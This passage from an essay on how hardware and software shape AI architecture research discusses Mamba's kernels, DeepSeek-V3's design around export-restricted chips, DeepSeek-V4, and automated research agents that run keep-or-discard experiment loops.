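The Mamba models, a type of state-space model, are a better-documented example. State-space models keep a fixed-size summary of the text, called the state, and update it after every token instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. The computation they need therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Early state-space models used the same update rule for every token. This allowed a mathematical shortcut that let GPUs process the whole text at once, but it prevented the models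 from ignoring unimportant tokens.

*Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, made the rule depend on the token. This change raised accuracy from 18% to 97% on a test that required copying scattered tokens and ignoring the filler between them, but it also ruled out the shortcut. Saving the state after every token would have taken perhaps 10 to 100 times as much memory as the layer's output, so Gu and Dao wrote a kernel that updates the state inside the GPU's small, fast memory and writes back only the output. When training needs the earlier states, the kernel recalculates them. With this kernel, the layer needed no more memory than a Transformer with FlashAttention, the standard fast kernel for attention.

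Some rival designs had no such code. The paper compares several models on texts of about 8,000 tokens, but results for two of them, RWKV and RetNet, are missing because their software ran out of memory or would have needed an unrealistic amount of computing. Readers couldn't tell from the comparison how well these two designs worked at that length.

Mamba still wasted much of the GPU because its updates didn't use the units that multiply grids of numbers, which provide most of a modern GPU's speed. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) simplified the update rule so that they could rewrite most of the work as such multiplications, accepting a slightly less expressive layer. The new layer, used in a model called Mamba-2, ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's own optimised kernel. It matched a newer version of FlashAttention on texts of about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast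 at 16,000 tokens.

Dao and Gu also changed Mamba's design to suit parallel training. When several GPUs share a layer, Mamba-2 needs half as many synchronisations as Mamba. They describe the software and methods built around Transformers as a major obstacle to adopting any new architecture.

Several companies have since used these designs. *Mambalaya* (2026) cites Nemotron-H and Jamba, which combine Mamba layers with attention, and Falcon Mamba, which has no attention. But Mamba had an unusual advantage, because its co-author Dao had also created FlashAttention. Someone with an equally good idea but no experience writing kernels might have published a slow model that few people tried.

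When Mamba-2 appeared, state-space models had matched Transformers only at small and medium sizes, so the case doesn't show that the hardware lottery had held back a better architecture. The hardware also influenced the version that succeeded. As *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains, Mamba-2's calculations can be ordered in two ways, and the choice depends on the length of the text, the size of the state and the hardware, not on which order models language better.

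### DeepSeek-V3 and its restricted chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had to design a large model for chips with deliberately slower connections. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that complied with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The company's network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but policy and regulations limited the cluster to just over 2,000.

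DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion process any one token. The experts a token needs may be on different servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), moving tokens between servers took about as long as the calculations. GPUs that alternated between the two would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek dealt with this partly through scheduling. Its DualPipe method divides the work into small pieces, so that a GPU can process one piece while the data for another is being transferred. This can nearly double the speed if all the communication happens during the calculations, and the company reports that almost all of it did. But each GPU had to hold two copies of its part of the model and set aside some of its processing units for communication.

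The company also restricted the model itself. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which are spread over eight servers in the arrangement that Zhao and colleagues describe. A token crosses the slow network once for each server it needs, then reaches the right GPUs through the faster NVLink. Without a limit, a token could need all eight servers. DeepSeek allowed each token to use experts on at most four, which halves the traffic in the worst case. The average saving is probably smaller. If the router chose experts at random, the limit would reduce the average number of servers per token from about 5.3 to 3.6, or by about a third.

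DeepSeek-V3's attention layers save memory. When a model generates text, it caches numbers it has computed for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. V3 compresses this cache to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3 405B. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and in theory double the speed. But the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up the products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, the engineers moved the partial sums to more precise storage after every 128 numbers. They also scaled small blocks of numbers separately, so that one extreme value wouldn't make all the others less precise. In trial runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the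 loss with 16-bit numbers.

The final training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 needed roughly a tenth as many calculations per token as Llama 3 405B, mainly because it uses few of its parameters at a time. It is hard to say how much each of the other choices saved, because DeepSeek tried them on smaller models and then combined them in a single full-size run. DeepSeek thought it would be too expensive to test them all separately at full size.

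A number format that DeepSeek invented and then dropped is perhaps the clearest documented case of the hardware lottery. The format stores numbers on a logarithmic scale. In tests on models with around 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats and took up no more space. But the GPUs converted numbers to and from the format slowly, which could add 50–100% to the time spent sending data, so the team didn't use it. For most ideas abandoned because of hardware, there is no evidence that they would have worked, but the team had already tested this one.

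### Did the restrictions cause the innovations?

Only some of DeepSeek's choices support the claim that a shortage of good chips makes engineers more inventive, though people often cite the company as proof of it.

The restriction on NVLink probably led DeepSeek to avoid tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share each multiplication. Zhao and colleagues say the method was inefficient over the slower connection. Meta had the full-speed version of the chip and used tensor parallelism for Llama 3, but that model had no experts and so needed a different arrangement anyway.

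The four-server limit is harder to blame on the export rules. It saves traffic on the network between servers, which ran at the normal speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that NVLink was about four times as fast as this network on the H800. By the same method, it would have been about nine times as fast on an H100, so sending a token once and forwarding it inside the server would have made at least as much sense. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a similar limit in the earlier DeepSeek-V2, which restricted each token to a few devices.

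Compressed attention also came from DeepSeek-V2. It reduces the memory needed to process long documents, which is useful to every company that has them, and the H800 had the same 80 gigabytes of memory as the H100. Faster arithmetic with 8-bit numbers would also have been useful to anyone. Nvidia's next generation of chips supported a similar way of scaling numbers in small blocks, so its designers evidently expected customers to want it.

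A shortage of chips overall is a more plausible cause than slow links. A company with 2,000 GPUs has a strong reason to get more out of each one. But companies with 16,000 GPUs also want to save money, and the evidence is selective, since we hear much less about any company that struggled with restricted chips than about the one that did well. A better test, which no one seems to have done, would compare many laboratories before and after they lost access to faster chips.

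*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes the company's next major model, reports that DeepSeek removed V3's limit on the number of servers after redesigning the way it divided the model. This suggests that the limit was there because of the network, and that better engineering later made it unnecessary. If the limit had improved the model, the company would have had a reason to keep it. The hardware seems to have determined many details of V3, but there is much less evidence that it produced the main ideas.

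### Whether other teams can use the results

If progress comes from thousands of adjustments that engineers have tuned together, one team's advance may be hard for another to use. A new layer might work well only with a particular kernel, network and way of dividing the model, so copying it would mean copying most of the system. Basic components would also become harder to replace as engineers built more code around them. Chip factories face a similar difficulty, since a new material that helps with one step can cause trouble in many others.

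DeepSeek-V4 shows that a lab can still adopt ideas developed elsewhere, though doing so can take extra work. It uses Muon, an optimizer that other researchers developed. Muon needs the whole grid of gradients for each set of parameters, but the usual memory-saving method splits these grids among GPUs. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that gives each GPU whole grids of roughly equal total size, which typically requires less than 10% extra memory. The company also adopted hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between layers. With the original design, training often became unstable in models with many layers, so DeepSeek first had to add a mathematical constraint.

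Ideas have also moved in the other direction. DeepSeek published its finished models, reports on its methods, and much of its code for communication and 8-bit arithmetic. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that other researchers found a way to avoid DualPipe's need for two copies of the model. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how well DeepSeek's models suit a Chinese computing system. With V4, the company tested its newer method of hiding communication on Nvidia and Huawei chips, and found that models in ordinary use ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this method as with strong alternatives.

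DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. If engineering-heavy advances were nearly impossible to reproduce, the gap would probably be much longer. This is the company's own rough estimate, though, and V4 also trailed the leading closed model in tests of knowledge. Nor does a short gap show that the recipes were easy to copy, because a company can also catch up by hiring experienced people, training on the answers of leading models, or knowing which results are possible.

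The estimate also has little bearing on smaller groups. V3's final training would have occupied all 2,048 GPUs for about 57 days. A university team can't repeat that run, but it can read the report and run V3 at almost 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about $10,000. Outsiders can therefore study or adapt a published design much more easily than they can test a different one at scale, so open models may broaden participation in AI research while also reinforcing the designs that are already dominant.

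### What cheaper code changes

Before AI agents could write good kernels, better tools were already making unusual designs easier to test. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a "software lottery" among versions of attention. FlashAttention is fast but supports only a few popular versions, and researchers who want another one face slow code and memory shortages. The paper's tool, FlexAttention, lets a researcher define a version in a few lines of code. To limit attention to nearby tokens, for example, the researcher writes a rule that one token can attend to another only within a certain distance. A compiler inserts the rule into a kernel that experts have already written. The resulting kernels ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 on versions that both tools support.

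A template helps only with ideas that fit it. *Flashlight* (2025) presents a more general compiler that doesn't require researchers to fit their code to set patterns. The compiler can be slower than FlexAttention when a rule excludes most tokens, because only FlexAttention skips the excluded blocks. *CuBridge* (2026) uses language models to analyze and rebuild kernels written by experts, which could eventually remove the need for templates.

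DeepSeek used another such tool, TileLang, to try out versions of attention quickly while developing V4. The design it chose compresses the text in two ways in different layers. On a text of a million tokens, V4's larger version needs 27% as many calculations per token as the company's previous model and 10% as much memory for its cache. We don't know whether DeepSeek would have found this design without the tool, but a design like this requires many new kernels.

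These examples support the prediction that researchers will test a wider range of ideas when engineering takes less time. If an AI agent can write a kernel in a day that would take an engineer six weeks, a laboratory can fairly test unusual layers that it would otherwise have ignored.

The opposite prediction is that research will drift towards whatever a program can score quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a simple system called autoresearch in 2026. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes how its agent repeatedly edits a training program, runs it, checks the result, and keeps or discards the change. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy had spent months tuning the training of a small GPT-2 model by hand. In one night, the agent found improvements he had missed, including settings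 that interacted in ways a person could easily overlook.

Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop where results can be measured objectively. He thinks people at the big laboratories trust their intuition too much. But he doesn't expect the same gains in work that is harder to measure, where he finds current models worse.

Agents can search among different designs as well as settings. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, which agents ran over 27 days on 16 GPUs. The paper presents this work as more than tuning settings. But the experiments were small. The cluster had 10,368 GPU-hours available, so each experiment took less than one GPU-hour on average. Experiments of that size would miss a design whose benefits appear only in a large model.

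In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tested 18 hypotheses about an image classifier and accepted two. The more valuable of the two adapted a method from an earlier paper and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. Training the same design for longer added about 1.35 percentage points, roughly five times as much. The result looks more like careful borrowing than a search of unusual designs, but the evidence is weak because it covers one agent and one type of model, and the paper is mainly about how the agent behaved.

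Later projects have applied similar loops to post-training, the software that runs models, and the search for attacks on AI systems, all of which are easy to score. This is also weak evidence of a drift toward easily scored work, because anyone comparing research agents needs a score, and human researchers pursued benchmark results long before agents could.

A keep-or-discard loop can reproduce the hardware lottery. Suppose each experiment is limited to ten minutes, and a new layer learns 30% more from each training step but runs at half speed because nobody has written a fast kernel for it. It completes half as many steps, so it scores worse and the agent discards it. A laboratory that runs thousands of these experiments will reject slow but promising ideas much faster than people did. If Lambert is right that AI models will become superb GPU engineers, the agent could write the kernel first.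 Whether it does will depend on how people set up the loop, because an agent rewarded only for its next score has no reason to spend time on a kernel.

Both predictions could come true, with laboratories trying a greater variety of designs but judging them by fewer measures. The cost of large experiments makes this more likely. If it costs $1 million to find out whether a new layer keeps its advantage in a big model, a laboratory will still test only a few layers at that size, and it will probably choose those with the best small-scale scores. Making code easier to write improves the initial small-scale tests much more than the final large-scale ones.

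It also does little about the chips themselves. Hooker put the cost of a new chip at $30–80 million and the development time at two to three years, and noted that manufacturers need a use that will last longer than that, so they design for methods that already sell. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence chip design by writing software for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which helps create a market for it. In its V4 report, DeepSeek directly asks chipmakers for faster signalling between GPUs and more spare power, and suggests that beyond a certain point they should stop using chip area for faster links.
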